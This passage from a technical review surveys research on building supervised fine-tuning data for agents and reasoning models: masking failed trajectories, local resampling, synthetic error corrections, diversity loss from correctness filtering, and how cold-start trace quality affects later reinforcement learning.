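Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on several versions of the data. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with seven attempts at each.

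| Training data | Trajectories | Issues resolved | Resolved at least once in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | – |
| Successful and failed, no mask | 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful only | 5,000 | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful and failed, mask on failed | 10,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Successful and failed, mask on both | 10,000 | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| Failed only, no mask | 5,000 | 28.5% | 42.3% |
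| Failed only, with mask | 5,000 | 29.7% | 43.2% |

Discarding the failed trajectories gains 2.4 points over training on everything, and keeping them but masking their harmful steps gains 3.7. A student trained only on failed trajectories resolves 28.5% of the issues, four times as many as before training, so most of what a student learns from trajectories doesn't depend on whether they succeeded.

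The 1.3-point advantage of masking over discarding is less certain than its 95% interval (0.4 to 2.3) suggests. The two students seem to come from one training run each, and Slinko and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved the score by 1.1 points on average. The comparison on failed trajectories alone is more reliable because it combines three training runs without the mask and two with it, and there masking raised the score by 1.1 points (0.4 to 1.8). Masking didn't increase the share of issues that the student could resolve at least once in seven attempts, which stayed at 45.8%.

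Discarding failed trajectories also left half as much data as masking them. The original collection contained nearly 10,000 successful trajectories, so a builder could have added more successes instead of masked failures. Comparing those two additions would better test whether failed trajectories are worth keeping.

Among 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. It flagged 7.1% of the steps in failed trajectories. If it was equally accurate there, about 15% of those steps were harmful, and the student still trained on nearly three-quarters of the harmful ones. A better critic might therefore help more, although this one already cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories.

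Masking the successful trajectories as well lowered the score by 2.8 points, which may be due to false alarms. The critic compares each step with the shortest solution it can come up with, and it is instructed to treat work on irrelevant files as harmful. But an agent often has to open a file to find out whether it is relevant. Successful trajectories contain fewer real errors, so a larger share of the flags on them should be wrong.

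Simple rules can find some errors more reliably. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a program that searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the responses that caused them, such as calls with invalid arguments. It ignores errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests, because a failing test is often what the agent was trying to produce. This mask improved the student by more than 2 points. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an even narrower mask, which covers only the turns with badly formatted commands in 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests. SFT on this data raised a 72-billion-parameter student from about 11% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the training.

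### Resampling only the failed part

If the builder still has access to the environment, the teacher can try the failed part again. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) do this for office-style tasks that combine several tools. Each task is a fixed sequence of subtasks, with a median of 20 per task. A separate program checks each subtask by inspecting the tool results and the changes to databases and files.

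Suppose the subtasks are to find a customer's order, change its delivery date and email the customer. The teacher finds the order but then changes the date of a different one:

1. The checking program sees that the wrong database entry has changed.
2. The system restores the conversation, the database and the files to their state just before the second subtask.
3. The teacher tries the second subtask again, up to a set number of retries.
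4. Once that subtask passes, the teacher goes on to the email.
5. When every subtask has passed, the successful segments form one continuous trajectory for SFT.

Mao and colleagues call this prefix-preserving rejection sampling. A program has verified every subtask in the kept prefix, and the new attempt gets real results from the restored environment. HEAL also kept the beginning of a failed attempt, but it used the teacher's uncertainty to choose where to cut and never checked the steps it kept.

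Restarting locally makes a large difference when tasks are long. For a task with 20 subtasks and three retries, the chances of obtaining a successful trajectory are:

| Success rate per subtask | One attempt | Up to four complete attempts | Up to four attempts at each subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 97% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the teacher misunderstands a subtask, it may fail in the same way every time.

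The method depends on saving and restoring the environment efficiently. The system gives each attempt a private copy of the databases and files but shares the tool programs among attempts. With 1,000 tasks, this cut the data uploaded to the agents' sandboxes from 774 to 35 megabytes.

Mao and colleagues compared prefix-preserving sampling with retrying complete trajectories, using the same pool of tasks and the same number of accepted trajectories. The student was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. With three retries, prefix-preserving sampling scored 1.85 points higher on Toolathlon-Verified and 2.17 points higher on AutomationBench, two tests of long tasks with many tools. The two methods nearly tied on a third test, Claw-Eval. Judging by the scores, Toolathlon-Verified appears to have 108 tasks, so a difference of 1.85 points would be two tasks.

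Both students had the same number of trajectories, so the gain can't come from more data. The mix of tasks is a plausible explanation, because complete attempts succeed mostly on short and easy tasks, while local retries also finish long and hard ones. Local retries would be preferable even if both students performed equally well, because retrying a complete trajectory means repeating up to 20 subtasks.

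Failures can also come from the environment. A tool may contain a bug, a task may be impossible, or a checking program may reject a valid result. Mao and colleagues had a model examine failed trajectories, identify the component responsible and correct it. After three rounds, the share of tool calls that returned errors in the selected trajectories fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. With the same tasks and number of attempts, the student's scores on the three tests rose by 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 points, which were larger gains than local retries produced. A builder with many failed trajectories should therefore check the tools and tests before attributing the failures to the teacher.

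### Keeping the error and adding a correction

Prefix-preserving sampling deletes the failed attempt, as SPLICE does with failed passages in mathematical traces. The student then sees few mistakes, and *ReGRPO* (2026) points out that training trajectories rarely include recovery steps anyway. It gives the example of an agent that reads receipts, whose training data shows it locating the right area and extracting the text. If a slight change in layout makes the agent crop the wrong area and get no text, the data contains no example of widening the crop for it to learn from.

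Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, add such recoveries on purpose. They start with a trajectory in which every call is correct and damage one call by swapping it with the next, repeating it unnecessarily, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. A language model then writes the error message that the tool might return. In a separate prompt, the model is given the original and damaged calls side by side and writes a short diagnosis, which a person edits. The corrected call is the original one.

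In a stock-keeping task, the original call might look up the number of pencils in the warehouse. The damaged call leaves out the item's name, and the simulated reply reports a missing argument. The diagnosis is that the call didn't specify an item, and the corrected call specifies pencils. Two people edited about 5,000 examples like this in 18 days.

Su and colleagues mainly use the data for RL, but also report an SFT version with Llama-3.1-8B. The test contains about 1,000 damaged calls of the same four kinds.

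| Method | Repaired in 1 attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt that asks for reflection | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| RL | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

SFT teaches the student to recover from some errors, more than a prompt alone does, but the student still fails to repair 97% of them on the first attempt. The training and test errors come from the same procedure. On BFCL v3, an independent test of tool use over several turns, the RL version raised Llama's score from 5.1% to 7.1%, but there is no SFT result for comparison.

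The diagnoses could leak information, much as answer-conditioned traces do. The model that writes a diagnosis is given the correct call, and Su and colleagues keep an example only if the diagnosis accurately describes how the damaged call differs from the correct one. The student gets only the damaged call and the error message. If neither the message nor the user's request reveals the right argument, the student learns to state a correction it cannot infer.

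Another weakness is that the simulated reply to every damaged call is an error. A real tool would often accept a repeated call, or return a believable result for the wrong item. *ReGRPO* avoids this by running the wrong call, so the student sees the empty text or error that the tool actually returns. GPT-4o then names the type of error, cites the evidence and proposes a fix before the corrected call.

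Each treatment of an error gives the student a different lesson:

| Treatment | Where the wrong call appears | What the student practises |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the error | Nowhere | Making the right call when nothing has gone wrong |
| Mask the error | In the context only | Continuing after a mistake as the teacher did |
| Add a diagnosis and correction | In the context | Explaining a mistake and then correcting it |
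| Train on everything | In the context and the loss | Making the mistake as well as recovering from it |

Masking works only if the teacher went on to do something sensible. A constructed correction guarantees a recovery, but it may involve mistakes the student would never make.

A rough calculation shows how much recovery is worth. If the student makes an error at each of n steps with probability e, and recovers from a proportion r of its errors, it completes the task with probability

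(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With 20 steps, a 5% error rate per step and no recovery, the student succeeds 36% of the time. If it recovers from half of its errors, it succeeds 60% of the time. Halving the error rate without recovery has the same effect. Clean trajectories are meant to lower the error rate, and trajectories with corrected errors are meant to raise the recovery rate, so a mixture of the two is reasonable. Neither Slinko and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report the direct test, which would train one student on trajectories with the errors deleted and another on the same trajectories with the errors masked.

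The best mixture also depends on the tools. A coding agent can easily undo a bad edit, so it benefits from practice at recovering. An agent that sends emails or makes payments often can't undo an action, so getting those calls right the first time matters more.

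## How filtering narrows the training data

Discarding failed traces changes the mix of those that remain, because some questions and some methods produce more failures than others. Fine-tuning can then make the student's behaviour narrower still. Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four different things here:

- Questions: how many problems the data covers, and how widely they range in topic and difficulty.
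- Strategies: how many different ways the traces solve a problem, as traces A and B do for the pencils.
- Teachers: how many different models wrote the traces.
- Outputs: how much the student's own attempts at one problem differ after training.

A data set can be diverse in one way but not in another. A million questions with one DeepSeek-R1 trace each would cover a wide range of questions, but all the traces would come from a single teacher, and there would never be two strategies for the same problem.

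### What a correctness filter keeps

Let π(z | x) be the probability that the teacher writes trace z, including its final answer, for question x. The rejection-sampling formula given with STaR then becomes

q(z | x) = π(z | x) · 1[z is correct] / P(correct | x)

where 1[z is correct] equals 1 for a correct trace and 0 otherwise, and P(correct | x) is the teacher's success rate on the question.

Filtering for correctness doesn't change how common one correct trace is relative to another for the same question, because it divides both probabilities by that question's success rate. Filtering narrows the data because success rates differ between questions and between strategies.

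Keeping only correct traces shifts the training data toward easy questions. If the teacher attempts each question eight times and solves easy questions 90% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, an easy question leaves 7.2 traces on average and a hard one leaves 0.4. The chance that a hard question leaves no trace is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Starting with 1,000 questions of each kind, the hard questions would supply only about 5% of the kept traces, and about 660 hard questions would have no traces in the training data.

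Keeping at most one trace per question would raise the hard questions' share of the training data to 25%, but wouldn't restore the hard questions that filtering removed entirely. With 64 attempts per question instead of eight, filtering would remove only 4% of the hard questions. Hints, as in STaR and SPLICE, can recover some of the removed questions with fewer attempts.

Suppose the teacher uses a common strategy in 90% of its traces and a rare one in 10%, and the common strategy succeeds 80% of the time and the rare one 40%. Out of 1,000 traces, a filter that keeps only the successful ones leaves 720 that use the common strategy and 40 that use the rare one, so the rare strategy's share drops from 10% to 5.3%. If a student learns these proportions exactly and becomes the next teacher, with the same success rates, filtering its traces reduces the share to 2.7%, and another round reduces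 it to 1.4%.

Losing a rare strategy that fails more often than the common one matters mainly when it solves problems that the common one can't. An average success rate doesn't show which problems each strategy solves.

### Why fine-tuning narrows the student further

In principle, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A strategy that makes up 5% of the traces would then make up 5% of the student's attempts. But most data sets have only one or a few traces per question. If a question has a single trace, the loss on that question is lowest when the student gives the trace a probability of 1, and repeated passes over the data move the probability toward 1.

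In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems and sampled 100 attempts at each GSM8K test problem. As training went on, the attempts contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and their texts became more similar. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

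The two measures can move apart because pass@1 is an average over problems, while pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread. Here is an invented example:

| | Success rate on each problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% on all of them | 40% | 98% |
| After training | 98% on half, 2% on the rest | 50% | 57% |

After training, the student has settled on one approach to each problem. Where that approach is wrong, further attempts mostly repeat the mistake.

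Dang and colleagues put this into a bound. If ρ is the student's success rate on a problem, then for k of at least 2

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ((1 − E[ρ])² + Var(ρ))^(k/2)

where E and Var are the mean and variance over the test problems. A higher average success rate raises the bound and a wider spread lowers it. In the example, the bound drops only from 98% to 95%, while pass@8 itself drops to 57%. The bound therefore gives the direction of the effect but can badly understate its size.

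The effect is milder for long reasoning traces. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, the model's attempts again grew more alike, but pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 still rose, though more slowly than before.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that training narrows outputs in this way. It compared models before and after RL and found that pass@5 and pass@10 usually rose along with pass@1. But the starting models, such as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, had already been through SFT, so the result isn't evidence about SFT. The comparison would also have missed a drop in pass@k that appears only at larger k.

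Dang and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k without new data by averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those of the checkpoint saved after the first pass. This also improved pass@1. Raising the sampling temperature also made attempts more varied, but it lowered the average success rate.

### Several strategies for the same question

The arrangement of strategies in the data can matter as much as their number. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters) on GSM8K questions. Half the solutions were in ordinary language and half were Python programs. Each question had only one kind of solution in one version of the data and both kinds in the other.

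When each question had only one kind of solution, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k at large k rose at first and then fell sharply. When each question had both kinds, pass@k dropped only slightly. The overall mix of solutions was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the solutions were distributed over the questions.

A trace records which strategy its writer chose, but seldom why. A student model that sees only one kind of solution per question has to infer the reason, and it may learn to rely on something irrelevant, such as the question's wording. Nguyen and colleagues found that such students assigned increasingly high probability to one kind of solution for each test question, while students trained on both kinds kept the probabilities more even.

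They also tested the explanation on puzzles in which the student follows a chain of variables to a target. A solution written forwards begins with a choice between branches, before anything shows which branch leads to the target. As training on these solutions continued, pass@k at large k fell, and the student became highly confident in its branch even when it was wrong. Pass@k did not collapse when the solutions ran backwards from the target, which removes the choice, or when they gave a short reason for each choice.

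The missing strategies are partly suppressed rather than forgotten. In other student models trained on mathematics, Nguyen and colleagues started each attempt with a token chosen at random from the eight most likely. This recovered much of the lost pass@k without retraining.

A correctness filter can remove the mix of strategies per question that protected these students. In the earlier example, the rare strategy appears at least once in the eight attempts for 57% of questions, but for only 28% after filtering. If the builder then keeps one trace per question to balance easy and hard problems, no question has two strategies left. Keeping up to two or three traces per question, chosen to differ, is a reasonable compromise between balancing the questions and preserving the strategies.

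### How much the number of teachers matters

Evidence about teachers is thinner. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version learned from about 2.2 million examples drawn from more sources, with the reasoning removed. The paper sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and used text embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, to measure how far apart the responses were.

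After SFT, the Think version had lost 62% of the base model's output diversity and the Instruct version 38%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow choice of teachers. That is plausible, but the Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's weights, and the two data sets also differ in format and content. The gap also didn't last. By the end of training, the Think version had lost 62% of the original diversity and the Instruct version 66%.

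Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring, so these figures describe the variety of final answers and don't show how many strategies the students tried. Part of the lost variety was among wrong answers, which should shrink as a model makes fewer errors. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

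### Asking the teacher for different strategies

Independent samples from one model often repeat its most common strategy with small changes in wording. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) instead has the model plan different approaches before solving the problem, and compares two ways of doing this. In GROOT, the model draws up a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and then which data structure to use, and picks several distinct paths through it. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches and estimates the probability of each.

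Each approach then goes into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model solves the problem as if it had thought of the approach itself. A program discards responses that mention the instruction. The remaining responses become training examples with the instruction removed from the prompt, much as STaR removes its hints.

Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own solutions to 1,833 hard programming problems, each of which it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They tested the trained models on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks and three training runs.

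| Training data | Attempts per question | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Independent, correct | 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Independent, correct | 64 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Independent at high temperature, correct | 64 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, correct | 4 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| GROOT, wrong | 4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling, correct | 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
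| Verbalized Sampling, wrong | 4 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

GROOT's four planned attempts per question trained a better student than 64 independent attempts did, and the extra planning call hardly changes that comparison. The planned attempts found correct solutions to only 155 of the training questions, while the independent attempts, sampled at high temperature, found them for 379. Since the better student trained on fewer questions, this is good evidence that diversity of strategies helps independently of how many questions are covered.

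Gurung and colleagues go further and conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness, because students trained on wrong traces with varied strategies outperform those trained on correct independent traces. This conclusion is less secure, since the advantage may come partly from having more traces and covering more questions. On such hard problems, four attempts per question yield roughly 7,000 wrong GROOT traces and at most 620 correct ones, and Gurung and colleagues don't appear to have equalised the sizes of the programming sets. The wrong-answer sets also cover nearly all of the questions. A student trained on wrong independent traces would be a better comparison, but their main results don't include one.

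The training sets were the same size in a second task, where the model plans the next passage of a story and a plan scores well if it helps predict the real text. After training on GROOT's worst plans, the model produced a good plan within eight attempts for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% after training on the best independent plans and 10.6% after training on GROOT's best. Varied strategies still helped, but GROOT's worst plans beat the best independent plans by only 0.7 percentage points, while choosing GROOT's best plans over its worst added 3.1 points.

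A stronger teacher did not remove the need for varied traces. With a longer output limit, the student reached a pass@64 of 13.4% on the two outside benchmarks when trained on independent traces from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 20.1% when trained on its own GROOT traces and 22.8% on its own Verbalized Sampling traces. All three scored between 39% and 40.3% on test problems from the same source as the training questions, so the advantage over the large teacher appeared only on unfamiliar problem sets.

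### Showing the model its earlier solutions

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, get different strategies without a separate plan. The model solves each problem five times in sequence. From the second attempt on, the prompt includes all of the model's earlier solutions and an instruction to use a different algorithm or approach. The researchers then use each solution as an ordinary training example, removing the earlier solutions from the prompt and not checking whether the solution is correct.

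They tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three programming tests. The control student trained on five independent solutions per problem.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@100, before and after | Change in pass@100 for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7%, 73.5% | 85.1%, 96.0% | +0.7 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5%, 64.8% | 74.9%, 87.4% | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7%, 29.3% | 50.7%, 63.2% | −3.4 |

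Pass@100 rose by about 11 to 12.5 points, but pass@1 fell. The student also used more varied program structures, even among its correct solutions, so the variety went beyond variable names. In these main results, the student was trained and tested on the same problems, though training gave it no information about which solutions were correct. In a separate experiment that used different problems for training and testing, the gains were 7, 13 and 17 points.

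Fithian and colleagues also removed the solutions that failed the tests, trained another student on the rest, and compared the two students on problems neither had trained on. Filtering changed pass@100 by +0.1, −0.6 and +3.2 points on the three test sets, and only the last change was statistically clear. It raised pass@1 by 1 to 2 points on all three. On DS-1000, the filter had removed 72% of the solutions. So a correctness filter need not reduce the variety of the student's outputs if the unfiltered data contains enough different strategies.

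Across nine models, the method helped most for those with the least varied programs, and some that were already varied lost coverage. Sequences of ten solutions per problem gave no better pass@100 than sequences of three or five, and lowered pass@1 further. The training examples were programs with no reasoning before them. Nobody has shown that the same gains occur with reasoning traces of thousands of tokens, where five earlier solutions would take up much of the prompt.

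### Changing the loss instead of the data

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, leave the traces as they are and change how strongly the student learns from each token. If p_t is the probability the student gives to the token in the trace, their loss is

L = Σ [−log p_t + M_t (p_t − ½)²]

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second is smallest when p_t is one half, so it discourages near-certainty. The second term applies only where M_t is 1, which happens when the student's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold. The developers set the threshold so that M_t is 0 at 70% of positions. The second term therefore applies where the student spreads probability over several possible next tokens, such as at the start of a new step, and not to the "84" after "7 × 12 =".

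Where M_t is 1, the slope of the new loss is −1/p + 2p − 1. At p = 0.8 it equals −0.65, compared with −1.25 for the ordinary loss, so the push towards greater certainty is about half as strong. The slope reaches zero only at p = 1, so the new loss is still lowest when the student is completely certain. The extra term therefore slows the concentration of probability but does not stop it.

Chen, Liu and Meng fine-tuned two students on 20,000 examples and then trained both with GRPO. The scores are averages over eight mathematics tests.

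| Student | SFT loss | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Extra term everywhere | 21.48 | 35.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SED-SFT | 22.04 | 37.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 43.33 | 56.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Extra term everywhere | 42.24 | 56.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 |

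After RL, the two students trained with SED-SFT scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher than with the ordinary loss, although both scored slightly lower before RL. The larger gain, for the Llama student, came from switching off SED-SFT's extra loss term at 70% of positions. At 50% or 80%, that student scored about 35.7, the same as with the ordinary loss.

Chen, Liu and Meng measured the diversity of the student's outputs by the overlap in wording between attempts. They don't report pass@k or the number of strategies, so it's uncertain whether the student used more strategies or only varied its wording. Changing the loss also can't restore a strategy that the filter has entirely removed from the data.

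### When fewer examples work better

More variety in the questions doesn't always help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many distinct examples the student saw. The examples were long traces covering mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and pass@n uses 16 attempts per problem on AIME and 4 on GPQA.

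| Distinct examples | Passes over the data | Olmo3-7B, accuracy | Olmo3-7B, pass@n | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 40.1 | 8.4 | 28.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 63.8 | 29.1 | 50.3 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 73.7 | 22.9 | 49.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 12.4 | 37.6 |

Olmo3-7B performed far better after training on 400 examples 128 times than after training on 51,200 examples once. The smaller Qwen model did best with eight passes and got worse with more.

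Much of the benefit of repeated passes probably comes from the model learning to finish its attempts before the output limit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32. An unfinished attempt can't score, which affects pass@n as well as accuracy.

Adding distinct examples may still help. In a second set of runs, on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, 16 passes over 400 examples gave a pass@n of 55.0%, while 16 passes over 1,600 examples gave 66.6%, though with four times as many updates. With traces from a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in examples raised pass@n only from 46.5% to 49.2%. For a builder with limited compute, it makes sense to make enough passes first and then add good examples.

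These results seem to conflict with the decline in pass@k that Dang and colleagues found after repeated passes, but the tests differ. Gemma-2-2B could already finish short school problems, so training could reduce the variety of its solutions, while Olmo3-7B first had to learn to finish a long trace. Olmo3-7B's uncertainty about each token also fell as its pass@n rose, so lower uncertainty about individual tokens does not by itself show that a student solves fewer problems.

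In these small sets, it may still matter which questions pass the filter. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 traces with correct answers and, separately, on 400 with wrong ones. Both models had a pass@16 of 80% on AIME 2024, and the one trained on wrong traces had a slightly higher pass@4 on GPQA (54.0% against 51.5%). Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces came from harder questions, which also fits the earlier comparisons of correct and wrong traces.

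Guha and colleagues got better results from one or two good question sources than from a mixture of many, probably because the weaker sources took the place of better questions. SFTProbe adds variety more selectively, by drawing equally from clusters of examples that affect the student differently. A builder can also add variety by taking questions from a few good sources and asking the teacher for several strategies for each question.

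## How trace quality affects later reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons so far tested students straight after SFT. When SFT serves as a cold start, the score after RL is the one that matters, and RL can erase or even reverse the difference between two training sets. The SED-SFT students, for instance, scored slightly lower than ordinary ones before GRPO and higher after it.

### Damaging the traces on purpose

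In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open base model, on deliberately corrupted solutions to GSM8K problems. They then ran the same GRPO training on each version of the model.

To make the errors realistic, they collected 601 wrong-answer traces from the model partway through a trial RL run and sorted them into six types, which covered 94% of the traces. In the pencil problem, the types would look like this:

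| Error type | Corrupted solution |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 59 = 23 |
| Invented number | 9 × 12 = 108, and 108 − 59 = 49 |
| Wrong operator | 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 + 59 = 143 |
| Wrong number from the question | 7 × 59 = 413, and 413 − 59 = 354 |
| Added step | 7 × 12 × 7 = 588, and 588 − 59 = 529 |
| Forgotten step | 7 × 12 = 84, so 84 remain |

Misra and colleagues used a program to insert one error into the first or last equation of a solution and recalculate everything after it. They tested three combinations of working and answer: wrong working with a wrong answer, wrong working with the right answer (a flawed positive), and sound working with a wrong answer. They also varied the corrupted share of the data from 10% to 100%. Six error types, two positions, three combinations and ten shares, plus one clean set, make 361 configurations.

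GRPO always used the original GSM8K questions and answers, and ran until scores stopped improving. The scores are pass@2.

| Cold start | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Fully corrupted solutions, average | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight correct three-line traces | – | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong three-line traces | – | 69.30% |

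At every level of corruption, the average after GRPO was within half a point of the clean result. The worst configuration ended 1.83 points below it. After SFT alone, the worst configuration was 43.57 points below the clean one and answered almost nothing correctly.

The three-line traces contain hardly any reasoning. In one, the problem is 655 + 115, the single line of working gives the sum as 26, and the final answer is also 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn the form of a solution from SFT and find reasoning that works through RL.

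Some of the collapse in scores after SFT had little to do with reasoning. Traces with sound working but a wrong final answer did the most damage, and flawed positives did the least. A student that works out 25 and then writes a different number on the last line gets no credit, but RL should easily correct that habit. The score without a cold start also depends partly on formatting, because the scoring program accepts an answer only after a fixed marker. With 32 attempts per problem, the student without SFT reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the others.

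The 69.30% score is also only weak evidence that wrong traces are better than correct ones. Eight correct traces with the same layout led to a score 8 points lower, but that gap looks more like chance than a benefit of bad arithmetic. With larger sets of up to 256 traces, correct and wrong versions scored about the same, and both beat the clean GSM8K solutions by as much as 9 points. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions limits what the student explores during RL. Writing style may matter too. Eight short examples leave the student's own style mostly intact, while GSM8K's solutions are terse and human-written, and Chandra and colleagues found that such solutions taught small models less than model-written traces did.

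The scores also measure only answers, and Misra and colleagues don't report whether the reasoning recovered too. The model that Mang and colleagues studied still produced many flawed positives (correct answers with flawed reasoning) after RL that rewarded only its answers. Flawed positives should be rarer on school arithmetic, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't directly discourage wrong steps that look harmless.

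### What the near-zero correlation means

Misra and colleagues also correlated each student's accuracy before GRPO with its accuracy afterwards. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on the number of attempts. The 95% interval for the lowest value is roughly −0.17 to 0.04, so any linear relationship in this experiment must be weak.

However, there was little variation in accuracy after GRPO to predict. As corruption increased, average accuracy fell by 30 points after SFT but changed by at most half a point after GRPO. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise between runs, which no measure taken before RL could predict. The correlation therefore repeats the earlier finding that the corrupted students all reached nearly the same accuracy, and it is little evidence about cold starts that lead to different results.

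The setting also favours recovery because the problems are easy, the untrained model already solves 22% of them on the first attempt, and a program can check every answer. Misra and colleagues tested only one small model and left harder data sets and larger models to future work.

### Better predictors than accuracy after SFT

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) studied cold starts that did lead to different results after RL. The study trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, using more than a million GPU-hours. By comparison, the per-run figures from Misra and colleagues imply about 1,700 GPU-hours for their 361 configurations.

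Repeating the data too many times and choosing the shortest traces both raised a student's score after SFT but prepared it poorly for RL. Eight passes over the same data gave a better score than two after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL. In one comparison with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a student trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.9 points higher after RL. The shortest traces resemble what the student already writes, so it learns them quickly but then gains less from RL.

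In most of the experiments, training twice on half the examples beat training once on all of them, both before and after RL. Kopiczko and colleagues got their best Olmo3-7B results from 32 passes, but they tested the model only after SFT, so 32 could be far too many for a cold start before RL.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) describes the same problem in models that look for security flaws in software. GRPO without a cold start gave the worst results. But GRPO helped less as the number of SFT passes increased, and eventually made the student worse.

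Kang and colleagues propose two measures to replace pass@1. The first is the SFT loss on held-out traces, which starts to rise when the student overfits. The second is pass@64. GRPO tends to make the student reliable on problems that it already solves occasionally, and pass@k at large k indicates how many such problems there are. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking each measure predicts and the actual ranking after RL.

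| What differed between cold starts | Student | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of traces | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of traces | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare different sets of traces, because each set has its own held-out examples and some are easier to predict than others. Pass@64 allows this comparison, but it requires at least 64 attempts per problem, and Kang and colleagues used 256.

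The advantage over pass@1 is large and consistent, though each correlation rests on only 10 to 17 students. Kang and colleagues also left out a third model, Qwen3-4B, whose results after RL were often the same whatever SFT it had received, and were made worse by some training sets. Pass@1 was still a reasonable predictor for the other two models, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, whereas Misra and colleagues found a correlation of zero.

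*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 students on logic puzzles and found that pass@k at large k did not always rank them correctly either. For one Qwen model, the training method with the best score after SFT had the worst score after RL.

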